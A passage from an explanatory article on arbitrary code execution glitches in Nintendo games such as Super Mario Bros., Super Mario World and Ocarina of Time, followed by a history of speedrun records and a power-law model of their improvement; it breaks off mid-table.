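| 16 to 1B | The ID of the enemy in each slot |

A long firebar, which is a rotating arm of fireballs, needs two slots, as does Bowser. When a long firebar appears, the program puts its first half in a free slot and then searches the flags for a 00 to find a place for the second half. The search doesn't stop at the end of the list, so if the first half took the last free slot, the program continues past address 14 until it finds a 00, then stores a value there. Writing to memory beyond the end of a list like this is called an out-of-bounds write.

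The value ranges from 80 for slot 0 to 84 for slot 4, depending on which slot holds the first half of the firebar. The first time this happens, the program writes the value to address 15, which has no effect because the game never uses that byte.

But address 15 no longer contains 00. When the player makes the firebar load again with the slots full, the search continues into the list of IDs. The green Koopa Troopa, a common turtle enemy, has the ID 00. The program overwrites that ID with 84, and the Koopa becomes an enemy that the designers never defined.

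When the program looks up the routine for enemy 84, it gets the address 0747. That address is in working memory, three bytes before the place where the game stores the buttons the players are pressing. In All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros., a related game with nearly the same level, players need ID 83 instead.

What the processor does at 0747 depends on whether Mario has just taken damage:

| Address | What the game keeps there | Before damage | Just after damage |
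|---|---|---|---|
| 0747 | Timer that starts when Mario takes damage | 00, interrupt | FE, a three-byte instruction |
| 0748 | Count of coins towards an extra life | skipped | part of the same instruction |
| 0749 | Counter for messages | 00, interrupt | part of the same instruction |
| 074A | Buttons on controller 1 | skipped | 6C |
| 074B | Buttons on controller 2 | 60, return | 8D |
| 074C | Nothing | not reached | 00 |

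Before Mario takes damage, the timer is 00. As an instruction, 00 interrupts the program, and the processor then resumes two bytes later. It reads another 00 at 0749 and skips two bytes again, which brings it to the byte that stores the second controller's buttons. Each button sets one binary digit of that byte. B adds 40 and Select adds 20, so holding both gives 60, the return instruction. Both buttons must be held on the second controller to keep the game from crashing while Mario gets into position.

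Then the run lets the firebar hit Mario. In *Super Mario Bros. 1 bugs and mechanics explained*, -7 describes the timer in the original game, which starts at FF and drops by 1 each frame. On the frame when the timer is FE, the processor reads a three-byte instruction, so it moves from 0747 straight to 074A. Both controllers' bytes are now ahead of it.

On the first controller, the run presses B, Select, up and down, which add up to 6C. On the second it presses A, up, down and right, which add up to 8D. A normal controller doesn't let anyone press up and down together, but an input file can contain both. With the 00 that follows, the three bytes are:

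6C 8D 00 = jump to the address stored at 008D and 008E

Those two addresses hold the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs. The run has placed the fireballs at positions 129 and 170, which are 81 and AA in hexadecimal. With the low byte first, they form the address AA81, which is in the middle of the routine that the game normally runs when Mario touches the axe behind Bowser. Nintendo's own code then sets the game's mode to 02, and the ending begins.

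The payload is one three-byte instruction. The player supplies two of its bytes with buttons, and two more bytes, for the destination, with fireballs. Everything else was already in the game, including a wrong table entry that happens to point close to the controllers.

With *Submission #10211* in February 2026, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues cut another 9 frames from the run. They describe 8-4 as the only known place in the game where this works. The original Super Mario Bros. and VS. Super Mario Bros. contain the same faulty search, but a flaw in the code becomes a route only when some level lets the player create the conditions for it. In 2025, alexyweb and colleagues thought the flaw was useless in those two games because no level put the right enemies together. They added that on a cartridge, the 00 instruction would probably trap the game in an endless loop. Players have since found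 another way to exploit the flaw in the disk version of the original game.

### Super Mario World: from scenery to controllers

Players had been running code in Super Mario World for more than a decade by then. A Japanese player called anta created the first version of the trick and uploaded an input file with notes in Japanese. Other players had to work out why the trick ended the game in the second level.

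The explanation that TASVideos published involves Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides. When Yoshi spits something out, the program stores the object's horizontal position in a list that starts at address E4. In the glitch, the number of the object is FF, far too large for the list, so the program writes to the wrong address:

E4 + FF = 01E3

This address is in the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it returns to after each routine. Yoshi's position on the screen therefore determines part of a return address. He must be at position 86 if he faces left, or 66 if he faces right.

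The return takes the processor into memory that holds parts of the picture and the random number generator, and the player has to get every important byte right. These bytes include the positions of some score numbers, a puff of smoke and pieces of Mario's cape. The random number generator must also advance exactly 1,197 times. It advances once each time a Koopa appears and three times each time a fish bounces on the floor, so the run uses nine Koopas and waits for 396 bounces (9 + 3 × 396 = 1,197).

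This showed that a player could finish the game with code made from scenery, but every extra instruction needed more scenery. A later run by antaasas made the game execute controller data instead. Masterjun, another maker of tool-assisted runs, writes that antaasas's run worked only because of an emulator bug. His own 2013 version works on a real console, and he explains it in notes on TASVideos.

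Masterjun makes the game create an object with the ID FA, which Super Mario World never uses. The program gets the wrong address for its routine and jumps into the list of pictures to draw on the screen. Each picture takes up four bytes in that list: its horizontal position, its vertical position, the number of its image and its properties. The SNES makes the buttons available from address 4218, so Masterjun needed these three bytes somewhere in the list:

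4C 18 42 = jump to 4218

He could produce 4C and 18 by moving an object to the right position, but he had little control over the image number. So he looked for an object whose image already had the number 42, and found the P-Switch, which Mario can carry. If the P-Switch lies at position 4C across and 18 down, its entry in the list is the jump instruction. A position of 19 down also works, though the processor then arrives one byte later.

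The P-Switch also had to be in the right place in the list, among bytes the processor could pass through safely. To arrange this, the run creates five Yoshis to fill slots and later sacrifices four of them, because otherwise a mushroom Mario needs would appear in the wrong place.

Once the processor reaches the controllers, it has eight bytes to read, two from each of four controllers, but a simple program that starts the credits needs 11. Masterjun solved this with an instruction that waits for the next frame and another that jumps back to the beginning, where the next set of buttons has arrived. The real console updates the buttons more slowly than one common emulator does, so he had to wait twice. He calls the result very unstable, but it let the player enter a program longer than eight bytes by spreading it over several frames.

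### Total control, by robot and by hand

*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) reuses roughly the first 100 seconds of the credits run for a different purpose and never goes to the credits. TASBot performed it on a real console in January 2014 at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning event.

After the takeover, the run uses eight controllers as a data cable. Each one provides two bytes, and the program reads all of them three times per frame:

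8 × 2 × 3 = 48 bytes per frame

At 60 frames per second, this is almost 2,900 bytes per second. Masterjun says he could have read the controllers 30 times per frame, but had to keep to what TASBot could supply. Players call this stage total control, because the payload can now be a whole new program. TASVideos gave the run its own category, and its editor feos explained that only a run with a better payload could replace it, not one with a faster takeover. dwangoAC (2022) says in *TASBot OoT ACE* that the TASBot community has since shown Super Mario Bros. running inside Super Mario World.

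All of these runs relied on prepared inputs, but SethBling, a YouTuber, showed that a person could do it with a controller. Kill Screen's *The hacker pulling off SNES glitches that only machines were supposed to* credits him as the first human to perform the credits warp on a console. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) explains that he used Koopa shells to write the code. When Yoshi eats an enemy that he should not be able to eat, the game runs the list of objects' horizontal positions as instructions. SethBling had arranged the shells so that these instructions changed the game's mode from 14, ordinary play, to 1C, a point midway through the credits. This took him about six minutes, and according to an update to the same page, another player, Carlsagan42, had finished in under two that day.

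In 2016, SethBling wrote a longer program by hand, a simple version of the mobile game Flappy Bird. Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* reports that he used Mario's coordinates to write the instructions into memory. The console was unmodified, though he had a few extra controllers with certain buttons held down. CGMagazine's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* reports that the code was 331 bytes long and took him about an hour and a half. At its 2014 rate, TASBot would have written the same 331 bytes in seven frames, but the basic trick clearly doesn't need superhuman timing.

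### Forty-one seconds

*Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) shortened the tool-assisted credits run further, to 41.68 seconds. It is only 8 frames faster than the previous run and uses a method Masterjun had already found, but its notes explain much more fully why the method works.

Yoshi can't normally eat a Charging Chuck, an enemy in American football gear. In this run, Mario grabs a coin just after Yoshi has started to eat it, which leaves Yoshi with nothing valid on his tongue. If a Chuck appears at that moment, it takes the coin's place. The game has no proper routine for eating a Chuck, so it jumps to address 14A13, where there is no memory.

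On the SNES, reading an address like this returns the last value that passed along the wires between the processor and memory. Players call this open bus. Here that value is 01, so the processor runs 01 01 as an instruction. That instruction reads a byte from elsewhere. In this level the byte is 17, which becomes the next instruction. This one reads from an address that depends on a copy of the controller input, so the player can choose the next value and sets it to 06.

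From there, a chain of accidental instructions has to take the processor to the controllers at address 4218 and turn off interrupts on the way, or they will keep sending it back. In the notes, Doomsday31415 describes the last step as a miracle. One address just before the controllers is only partly open bus, and the processor reads FB from it, an instruction that happens to switch it into a mode where the interrupts no longer interfere.

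The earlier payload took five frames, and the new one takes three. It saves space by calling Nintendo's existing routine for setting up the credits. One byte is both the end of one instruction and the start of another. The team also wrote two-frame payloads, but they worked only in an emulator, whereas the published run also works on a console.

### Holding a rock that is no longer there

Ocarina of Time has a different fault. It involves a pointer, which is a stored address that tells the program where to find something.

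The game loads rocks, doors and villagers as Link moves around, and unloads them when it no longer needs them. These objects share one region of memory with the code that controls them, and the game reuses any space that becomes free. When Link picks up a rock, the game stores a pointer to it in Link's data. While he carries the rock, the game uses that pointer to update the rock's position and angle to match his.

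If the camera is too far away, the program stops updating the rock. If Link then walks into another area, the program unloads the rock but does not erase the pointer to it. Link walks on with his arms raised and nothing above his head. The program keeps writing his position and angle to the memory where the rock was stored, even after something else has loaded there. Players call this stale reference manipulation, a kind of flaw programmers call use-after-free.

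Majora's Mask, the next Zelda game, has the same fault, and ZeldaSpeedRuns lists which bytes change. The three coordinates of Link's position overwrite 12 bytes, and his angle overwrites another four. The angle is the most useful because a player can give it any 16-bit value by turning round. The coordinates' format makes some values impossible to reach.

In October 2019, a player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that an object caught by Link's boomerang had turned into a door. Players had seen something similar with a type of bomb in 2007, but they had much weaker tools for examining the game's memory then. According to notes on TASVideos, players achieved ACE about a month after the new discovery and total control another month later.

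The run that comes with these notes lasts 6 minutes 37.33 seconds, which is 13 minutes 32 seconds shorter than the previous official submission to the site. Much of the run consists of actions that put objects in the right places in memory. Link collects every rupee (the game's currency) that doesn't reappear in the starting village, which frees up space. He also crosses the boundary between two areas several times, sometimes as he begins to charge his sword and sometimes with the camera facing away from a villager called Mido. Each crossing changes which objects the game loads and where it puts them.

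Another glitch then sends the camera away from Link. He picks up a rock, the camera gets too far from it, and he carries it across the boundary so that it unloads. When he comes back, the game loads the code for another object into the same area of memory. This object gives rupees to players who jump across some platforms in time. Link puts down the unloaded rock while his angle is between 821A and 8245, a range of 44 out of 65,536 possible values. The game writes the angle over part of a branch instruction in the new object's code, so the branch now leads to Link's data.

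There the processor finds two more angles next to each other: the direction in which Link last moved and the direction in which he last targeted something. The player has already set these to 0804 and 75E4. Together they make one instruction:

0804 75E4 = jump to 8011D790

This is the address of the controller inputs. On the Nintendo 64, an instruction takes up four bytes and must start at an address that is a multiple of four, and only the data from controllers 1 and 3 does. For six frames, controller 3 supplies a jump that returns safely to the game, while controller 1 supplies the payload. Controller 1's instruction loads a number into a register the game never uses on one frame, and stores that number in memory on the next. Three such pairs are enough to store the two halves of the address of a credits scene and then the value that makes the scene play.

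The player writes the cutscene number directly, unlike in the wrong warp from the Deku Tree. dwangoAC's talk describes a longer version for TASBot, in which a human player sets up the glitch. Four loading stages, each faster than the one before, then put a much larger program into memory.

### What code execution changes

Getting the Space Jump Boots early in Metroid Prime opens up one new path and whatever follows from it. A wrong warp leads to one wrong place, which someone can work out from the entrance table. After either trick, the game still applies its own rules to the player, whereas ACE lets the player decide what the processor does next.

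This is still play in the sense of the rule s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t)), because nobody has changed the cartridge or the console, and the whole run is still a list of button presses. But under F, the processor runs whatever the program counter points to. Once the counter points to bytes the player controls, the player can use F to change almost anything in s.

A short program called a loader is enough to do this. TASVideos gives one that threecreepio built for the disk versions of the Mario games. Each frame, it reads a controller and stores the buttons as one byte at the next address. After filling 256 bytes, which takes a little over four seconds, it runs them as a program. The new program can read in a longer one, change the world number or load a different game.

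Nobody knows what share of the possible states of the NES's working memory a player can reach without ACE. With a loader, the player can reach practically all of them, because they can write any value to any byte of that memory. On the disk system, the player can also rewrite the game's program, because it is stored in writable memory.

The hardware still sets limits. The payload can call a cartridge's program or ignore it, but cannot alter it. Data comes in only as fast as the game or the loader reads the controllers. The player also has to get a loader running first, often with few bytes or instructions to work with. The Lost Levels run controls four bytes at the crucial moment. The Ocarina of Time run can use only instructions whose bytes match some combination of buttons and stick positions. "Arbitrary" therefore describes what a player can build up to, and some players stop well short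 of it because they only need to reach the credits.

Once a player can run arbitrary code, a list of routes is no longer much use. In The Lost Levels, the player could jump into the axe routine, as the published run does, or change the game's mode directly. These routes share the same seven and a half minutes of play and differ only in the payload. Every other program that reaches the ending is another route, which also affects any estimate of how many routes a game contains.

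Arbitrary code execution also complicates rules about what counts as finishing a game. When the Lost Levels run appeared, feos argued on TASVideos that it should replace the ordinary record, since it was 20 seconds faster and skipped only part of the last level. HappyLee replied that ending the game with a glitch was a different goal from touching the axe and saving the princess. Another player pointed out that the run had 20 seconds to spare, enough to create an axe next to Mario and touch it. Requiring the axe would therefore have changed only the payload. The site gave the run a separate category.

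Players had a similar argument about the first credits glitch in Super Mario World. One of them, p4plus2, explained that the console has no built-in definition of winning. The program has a mode number, which is 14 during a level and 29 on the final screen, where the game does nothing more. The glitch set the number to 26, the start of the fade to that screen, so p4plus2 counted it as a win. Derakon asked whether it would also count if a player set the "win" bit in a saved game while partway through a level.

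ZeldaSpeedRuns avoids the problem by regulating the technique instead of the result. It divides stale reference manipulation in Majora's Mask into three levels: changing data, changing which existing routine the game calls, and running the player's own code. Every category that permits the glitch allows changes to data. The other two levels are allowed only in Any%, Low% and a category called No Source Requirement.

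## Super Mario Bros.: a route found after forty years

The search for arbitrary code execution (ACE) in the original Super Mario Bros. grew out of a Lost Levels crash that LuigiSidekick posted on 13 March 2025. Once speedrunners had put the crash to use, the player's reaction was "How the hell did I do that?", according to GamesRadar.

The original game has the same faulty search for a free enemy slot, but on 1 April alexyweb and colleagues judged that none of its levels would let a glitched enemy appear.

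One member of that team, threecreepio, decided to check anyway. In the notes to the run that eventually resulted, threecreepio recalls being "confident that it was of course not possible".

Infobae's *Después de 40 años encuentran un nuevo secreto en Super Mario Bros* (2026) says that people had considered arbitrary code execution impossible in the game because of the console's technical limits and because they thought they had already found everything. That was a reasonable belief, since the program is smaller than most on the NES, players have a complete disassembly of it, and they have practised the game almost to its limit. PlayGround.ru's *В двух кадрах от абсолютного идеала* reports that Niftski's record for normal play, 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, is two frames slower than a tool-assisted run that keeps to what an ordinary controller allows.

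Not every expert had ruled out ACE before the discovery. In *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, -7 considered whether the game was too simple for it and answered "not really, no", since players were still finding new bugs. The FAQ does rule out one approach that works in Super Mario Bros. 3. That game rereads the controllers until two readings agree, to get around a hardware fault that recorded sound samples can trigger, and players exploit the rereading to finish the game from its title screen. Super Mario Bros. doesn't use such samples, so it doesn't reread the controllers.

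The FAQ also describes a lead on the disk version. If Mario kills Bowser with fireballs, the program replaces him with another enemy, which it looks up by world number in a table of eight entries. In the glitched world 253, it reads far past the end of the table and gets enemy 101, which doesn't exist. The processor then jumps to address 2060. But -7 warned that reads from that area can differ between consoles, and that the player has little control in that level over the memory that matters. Reaching world 253 also takes a cartridge swap or very lucky memory contents at power-on. The 2026 route also goes through address 2060 but reaches it in a different way.

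### Months of dead ends

Threecreepio worked on the disk version because the instruction 00 doesn't crash the game there and because the disk's Minus World has an unusual supply of enemies. They appear because the program reads some of its own code as enemy data. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* describes an endless void of enemies beyond the first level's flagpole. No designer placed these enemies, so a review of the levels Nintendo built would not include them.

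The recipe from The Lost Levels needs a green Koopa and two large enemies, such as long firebars or Bowsers, that appear when the enemy slots are nearly full. World -1 has many Bowsers, some of them surrounded by Koopas.

The first idea was a known trick called the vine glitch, which changes where the program starts reading enemy data in underwater levels. On 30 March, threecreepio discussed it with another player, AndrewG, but in world -1 it produced nothing they could use. From April to October, threecreepio repeatedly gave up and tried again, testing every combination of enemies that the game would produce. World -1 counts as an underwater level, where the program skips much of the usual enemy behaviour. Mario can't stomp on anything, and enemies don't turn round when they bump into each other. The later Bowsers are too far away to reach before time runs out, and the Koopas never appeared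 in the right places for the recipe.

At the end of 2025, threecreepio asked other players for help. On Christmas Day, threecreepio, Kosmic, Lain and Simplistic6502 set up a group chat. Simplistic6502 soon became convinced too that there was no hope.

Then threecreepio and Kosmic went over the reasons for failure again. One was that a single Goomba, a small walking enemy, went left when they needed it to go right. As they talked, threecreepio remembered that the harder second quest replaces every Goomba with a Buzzy Beetle. A Buzzy Beetle turns towards the player when it lands, and this one starts high in the air. If the player waits on the right side of the screen, the beetle lands, turns right and walks up to Bowser, where it fills the last slot the team needed.

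Players had known about the beetles since the 1980s. On the disk version, the Minus World also gave the team a quick way to unlock the second quest.

### Past the enemies and into the player's state

The beetle filled the slot, but there was still no green Koopa, whose ID of 00 stops the search in The Lost Levels. Without one, the search passes over all the enemy IDs and continues through memory:

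| Address | Contents | After the first Bowser | After the second Bowser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0F to 14 | Flags for the enemy slots | no usable 00 | no usable 00 |
| 15 | Unused | filled | filled |
| 16 to 1B | Enemy IDs | no 00 | no 00 |
| 1C | Unused | filled | filled |
| 1D | Player's state | 00 | 84 |

The first Bowser fills both unused bytes, at addresses 15 and 1C, because the program also writes an enemy ID for his second half, which it doesn't do for a firebar. It had seemed that each byte would need its own Bowser and that only a third could do anything useful, which was more than the team had.

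The second Bowser therefore changes the player's state, a number that selects the routine for standing, jumping, climbing and so on. It is 00 when the player is on the ground. Simplistic6502 worked out what happens when it becomes 84. The program doubles the number, as it does with enemy IDs, but one byte can't hold the result:

2 × 84 = 108, which leaves 08

The list has four two-byte addresses, at positions 0 to 7. The two bytes starting at position 8, just past the end, form the address 2060. If Bowser appears in an earlier slot, the program writes a value from 80 to 83. That value loses its top digit in the same way and selects one of the four normal routines, so Bowser has to take the last slot.

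The processor had now left the program, but address 2060 belongs to the graphics chip's registers, through which the two exchange data, rather than to working memory. Simplistic6502 knew almost nothing about how these registers behave while the chip draws a picture and assumed they were useless. The group doubted that any emulator reproduced this behavior accurately enough for testing, and threecreepio checked everything else the beetle made possible and found no better option.

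### One instruction from a squid's height

OnehundredthCoin, who was writing an emulator, heard Kosmic say on a live stream that ACE in Super Mario Bros. was extremely close but not possible. Kosmic planned to make a video about it, but OnehundredthCoin asked him for the details instead of waiting.

OnehundredthCoin had recently written a set of accuracy tests for people who make emulators. One test checks what the processor reads from address 2004 at every step as the graphics chip processes one line of the picture. The chip has eight registers, which repeat from 2000 to 3FFF, so address 2064 refers to the same register as 2004. When the processor jumps to 2060, it soon reads 2064 as an instruction.

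At that moment the chip is checking which moving objects it must draw on the next line. Register 2004 shows the data the chip is handling, and about half the time this is the vertical position of the last object in the list. That object is part of a Blooper, a squid that follows the player, so the player can choose the value by controlling the squid's height.

The next two registers can't be read properly, so they return the same value again. This gave the team one instruction made of three identical bytes. OnehundredthCoin copied the game's memory into the new emulator, which couldn't yet run disk games, and tried all 256 values. About 20 of them wrote to a potentially useful place, and threecreepio compared each one with the disassembly to see what it would change.

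The most promising was 8F, which damaged the routine that scrolls the screen. The processor then jumped into the memory that stores the enemies' speeds, and threecreepio got it to within 20 bytes of the controller inputs. The data in between always sent the processor back or crashed the game.

Then Simplistic6502 noticed that the program had just loaded the number of the current player into X, one of the processor's registers. X is 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi, the second player's character. Some of the instructions add X to the address they write to, so playing as Luigi moves their target by one byte. This made a different value useful:

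9C 9C 9C = store (Y AND 9D) at address 9C9C + X

The Y register holds 0A here, and 0A AND 9D is 08. With Mario, the 08 replaces the distance of a branch. With Luigi, it goes to 9C9D and replaces the next instruction, in the routine that controls mushrooms and other power-ups.

The player has now changed one byte of Nintendo's program in the disk system's writable memory. The disk doesn't change, but the altered byte stays in memory when the player resets the game.

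### From a mushroom to the ending

The original instruction looked up the type of power-up. The new one, 08, saves the processor's status as one byte on the stack, which also holds return addresses. No later instruction removes that byte. When the routine ends, the processor uses the byte, 33, as half of the return address and 0F as the other half. It adds 1, as on every return, and continues at 0F34.

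The console's 2 KB of working memory repeats at higher addresses, so 0F34 is the same byte as 0734. The controller inputs that the team had used in The Lost Levels are stored only 22 bytes later. According to threecreepio, it took 15 minutes to get from testing this change to ACE that the player could control easily.

The processor still has to run those 22 bytes without freezing, which depends on the level. One of the bytes is the number for the level's backdrop. Finishing the game lets a player choose a starting world, but 1-1, 4-1 and 6-1 don't work because their mountain backdrop is 02, an instruction that freezes the processor. The run uses 3-1, whose backdrop is 03, a harmless instruction. Another of the bytes counts how far the game has read through the enemy data. It is also 02 at first, so the player stomps on a flying Koopa and kicks its shell into another Koopa. This frees an enemy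 slot, so the game reads further and the count rises to 03.

When the mushroom has risen out of its block, the processor starts to run the controller inputs, one instruction per frame. Simplistic6502 wrote a payload of 12 instructions, the first seven of which prepare addresses for the others to use. Horizontal positions supply some of the numbers. The program stores world 3 as 02 and world 8 as 07, and the payload gets from one to the other with an addition, a doubling and another addition:

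02 + 1 = 03, 03 × 2 = 06, 06 + 1 = 07

The game's mode then doubles from 01 to 02, which starts the ending. HappyLee learned some of the processor's instructions during the project and saved two frames by putting Mario and the shell in the right positions.

The finished run goes through the Minus World once to unlock the second quest and again as Luigi to change the byte. Then it resets the game and plays 3-1. threecreepio also built loaders for other uses, which can put the player in any world or load a new program.

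### Why nobody had seen it

The members of the team knew different things. threecreepio knew the enemy data and the disassembly, and had done the earlier work on The Lost Levels. Simplistic6502 understood the player-state jump but couldn't see a use for the address it led to. OnehundredthCoin knew what that address would return but, in the notes to an earlier run on TASVideos, had admitted knowing very little about making tool-assisted runs of Super Mario Bros. HappyLee has made many of the fastest of those runs but says ACE is not a strong area.

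Even someone with all this knowledge would have had little reason to combine it. The graphics test was for emulator developers, and the beetles were there to make the second quest harder. Each fact became useful only after the team had reached the step before it. Kosmic's explanation of why the exploit didn't work also mattered, because OnehundredthCoin learned from it exactly which problem was left.

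When alexyweb and colleagues discussed whether the exploit from The Lost Levels would work in other games, they claimed only that no level layout would produce the glitched enemy it needs. As far as anyone has shown, they were right about the faulty search. The 2026 run never uses that search to turn an enemy into a glitched one, although threecreepio spent months trying to do so.

The belief that ACE was impossible also depended on the false premise that the faulty search could lead out of the program only through a glitched enemy. The search looks for any 00, whatever the byte is for. If a green Koopa had been in the list, the program would have overwritten its ID and stopped there. The absence of a Koopa ruled out the known route, but it also let the search continue to the player's state, which helped make the new route possible.

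To justify the stronger belief, someone would have had to trace every byte the faulty search could change, in every situation a player could create, and then everything that might follow. Nobody had done that. The failures between April and October were good evidence against the methods threecreepio was trying, but much weaker against methods that depended on the graphics chip, which the search for a working method had not yet covered.

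This one case shows that experts can be wrong about a very small program, even after forty years of play and with the full listing available. It can't show how often they are wrong, because it became famous only because they were, and nobody reports the many similar judgements about other games that players must have got right.

### A route that some consoles reject

The exploit does not help players finish the game faster. HotHardware reports a time of about 5 minutes 15 seconds, which is roughly 20 seconds slower than the fastest normal play, though the two times may not be measured from the same point. Kotaku says the trick needs pixel-perfect inputs and would probably get its own category even if someone made it faster. In Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*, Kosmic says it's "more so about the achievement of making it possible and solving it". TASVideos accepted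 the run in its Alternative class, separate from the ordinary record.

It also doesn't work every time. Kosmic has played the inputs back successfully on original hardware at least three times, but other attempts failed. The processor and the graphics chip run from the same master clock at different speeds, and each time the console powers on, they start with one of four possible offsets. With one of these offsets, the processor reads a different value from register 2004, so if nothing else mattered, the run would work three times out of four.

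Timing also depends on the graphics chip, which skips a tiny step on every second frame and doesn't restart that pattern when the console is reset. The effects vary between consoles, and Kosmic's behaved quite differently from the ones OnehundredthCoin owned. On consoles with revision E or earlier of the graphics chip, the processor can't read register 2004, so the run can't work.

These offsets are part of the starting state s(0), so the same button presses can lead to the ending once and a crash the next time, and the player can't tell in advance which it will be.

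### What is still missing on the cartridge

On the cartridge version, the Minus World is a dead end, and the squid's height can't change a program in read-only memory.

Players have run their own code in the cartridge version, but only with the help of a second game. OnehundredthCoin submitted the first such run to TASVideos as an April Fools' entry in 2023. It starts in Super Mario Bros. 3, where a player can take control in about a fifth of a second. The run writes a payload into an area of memory that Super Mario Bros. doesn't clear at startup. It also sets the starting world to N, the 23rd, and makes the memory look as if Super Mario Bros. had already been running. Then the player swaps the cartridges with the power on. The older swap with Tennis is not enough, because Tennis clears the area that the payload needs.

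In world N, Mario collects a fire flower and kills Bowser with fireballs. The program reads past the end of the table of Bowser's disguises, as in -7's lead, and this time gets object C9. After two more wrong jumps, the processor ends up on open bus, as in the 41-second run of Super Mario World, and runs the value 53 as an instruction. That instruction halves the byte that records which controller buttons are pressed, and the result becomes the next instruction. If the player holds A, the byte is 80, so the next instruction is 40, which sends the processor to the payload.

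The 2023 run crashed on a real console because the emulator left the original value on the wires, while the console left the halved one. The run supplied 40, so the console got 20. Changing the button from B to A fixed the crash. In 2024 OnehundredthCoin submitted a longer version that plays a music video by reading the controller 5.8 million times in three and a half minutes. Alyosha confirmed on TASVideos that it works on a console too.

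HappyLee points out that speedrunning rules normally ban cartridge swaps, so this method doesn't count as an unintended route in the sense used here. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a way to run code on the cartridge without a swap. The swap provides the starting world and the payload, but the jump out of the program happens during play on an unmodified cartridge. A route without the swap would have to reach a suitable jump and write the payload through play alone.

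## How discoveries have arrived over the decades

The route that players found in Super Mario Bros. after forty years is a single find, so it can't show whether many more remain. A long, dated history of finds is more useful, and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time has one of the fullest. Its any% record has fallen from almost seven hours to less than four minutes.

### The Ocarina of Time record

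Reid puts the record at 6 hours 45 minutes in 2003, 5 hours 4 minutes in 2005, around 18 minutes from 2013 to 2020, and 3 minutes 47 seconds now. These figures are roughly right, but some are better supported than others.

Only Reid gives the exact 2003 time, though Ray, in *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’*, also describes runs of about seven hours in that period. For the 2005 time, a forum thread, *Looking for TSA's Legend of Zelda 33:34 speedrun*, lists runs of 5:25, 5:04 and 4:57 (hours and minutes) by a player called TSA, but Speed Demos Archive, which hosted them, later removed them. According to Ray, TSA had spliced together recordings from different attempts to fake lower times. The site still lists a 4:46 run by Mauri Mustonen, who beat TSA's time on the slower European version of the game. So by about 2006, it was possible to finish in five hours without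 cheating.

Speedrun times for *Ocarina of Time*, summarized as "around 18 minutes", fell slowly, by about two minutes in five and a half years. The ZeldaSpeedRuns leaderboard lists a run of 19:05 from December 2013. Zelda Dungeon's *Cosmo Wright Breaks the Ocarina of Time World Record!* (2014) reports 18:56 the following March, and Zelda Universe's *Ocarina of Time's new any% speedrun record is now under 17 minutes* (2019) reports 16:58.

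The current record appears to be CountLG's 3:47, which ZeldaSpeedRuns dates to 11 October 2024. GamePro's *Zelda* feature on the game's glitches also gives 3:47 as the record. Put together, the series looks like this:

| Date | Time | Main change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6:45:00 | |
| 2005 | 5:04:00 | Faster play, few glitches |
| 2006 | under 3:30:00 | Route that skips three dungeons |
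| Late 2008 | about 1:20:00 | Bottle glitch that writes to the inventory |
| Early 2012 | 54:02 | Clip through a door that skips three more dungeons |
| By April 2012 | 46:52 | Wrong warp to the credits |
| April 2012 | 34:59 | Wrong warp from the first dungeon |
| July 2014 | 18:10 | Smaller glitches and better play on the same route |
| July 2019 | 16:58 | A quicker way to get a bottle, and better play |
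| February 2020 | 9:56 | Arbitrary code execution |
| October 2022 | 3:54 | Faster routes using code execution |
| October 2024 | 3:47 | Better play |

New glitches account for most of the large drops. The 2006 route worked because the game opens the way to the final castle after checking for only two of the five medallions that the adult hero earns from dungeons. On 26 April 2007 a player called Acryte found a way to get those two medallions without entering the dungeons. The player puts a bottle on the button meant for the sword. When the bottle is used, the program works out where to store the bottle's new contents from the wrong starting point. If a certain broken sword is on another button, the program writes those contents over the list of medallions. Ray calls the discovery heartbreaking for players who had spent years practising the old route.

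Better play usually brings much smaller gains than discoveries do, although the two are hard to separate completely. Between April 2012 and July 2014, the record almost halved without a change in the basic route. Players became faster, but they also found a way past a character who blocks the path and a way to use a falling rock to throw themselves through a door. Some switched to the iQue, an official Chinese console on which the text runs faster.

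Once runners settle on a route, better play alone improves the record by seconds or less. TheGamer's *Ocarina of Time speedrun world record* reports a 2021 run of 6:53.950 that beat the previous record by 33 milliseconds. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda* credits Murph_E with four records, the last about four and a half seconds faster than the first.

In early 2020, players cut seven minutes from the *Ocarina of Time* record in about a month, after needing more than five years to cut two. When the record reached 16:58 in July 2019, Zelda Universe wrote that the next one might take another four years "unless something new is discovered". Phenixx Gaming's *Ocarina of Time World Speedrun Records Get Smashed* (2020) reports that MrCheeze found a tool-assisted way to jump to the credits on 3 January 2020 and repeated it on a real console on the 15th. The record fell four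 days later and was under 13 minutes within weeks. Kotaku Australia's *Ocarina Of Time Speedruns Are Now Under Ten Minutes Because Reality Is* (2020) reports that it was down to 9:56 by February.

### A power law for world records

Ocarina of Time might be an exception, so it helps to look at many games. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) took the 100 most popular games on the leaderboard site speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records by October 2022, which gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records.

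They found that each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than the one before, and that the decline follows a power law. Their model is:

log log(R(t) / R(t+1)) = α + β log t + ε

R(t) is the time of the record numbered t in a category, so R(1) is the first. The inner logarithm measures the relative improvement from one record to the next, and is about 0.01 for an improvement of 1%. The number α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is random error. Without the outer logarithm and the error, the rule becomes:

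improvement ≈ e^α × t^β

For the first 50 records in each category, the average values were α = −2.484 and β = −0.934. These values imply that the first improvement is typically about 8%, the tenth improvement about 1% and the fortieth about 0.3%.

The value of β also affects whether a record has a floor above zero. If β is below −1, improvements shrink so quickly that the record approaches such a floor; otherwise, the formula lets the record fall towards zero, however slowly, though no real run can take zero seconds. The estimates are so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether the typical record was approaching a floor.

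To test the model, they fitted it to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the 1,481 improvements that followed. They compared it with a forecast of no improvement at all:

| Measure of error | Predicting no improvement | Power-law model |
|---|---|---|
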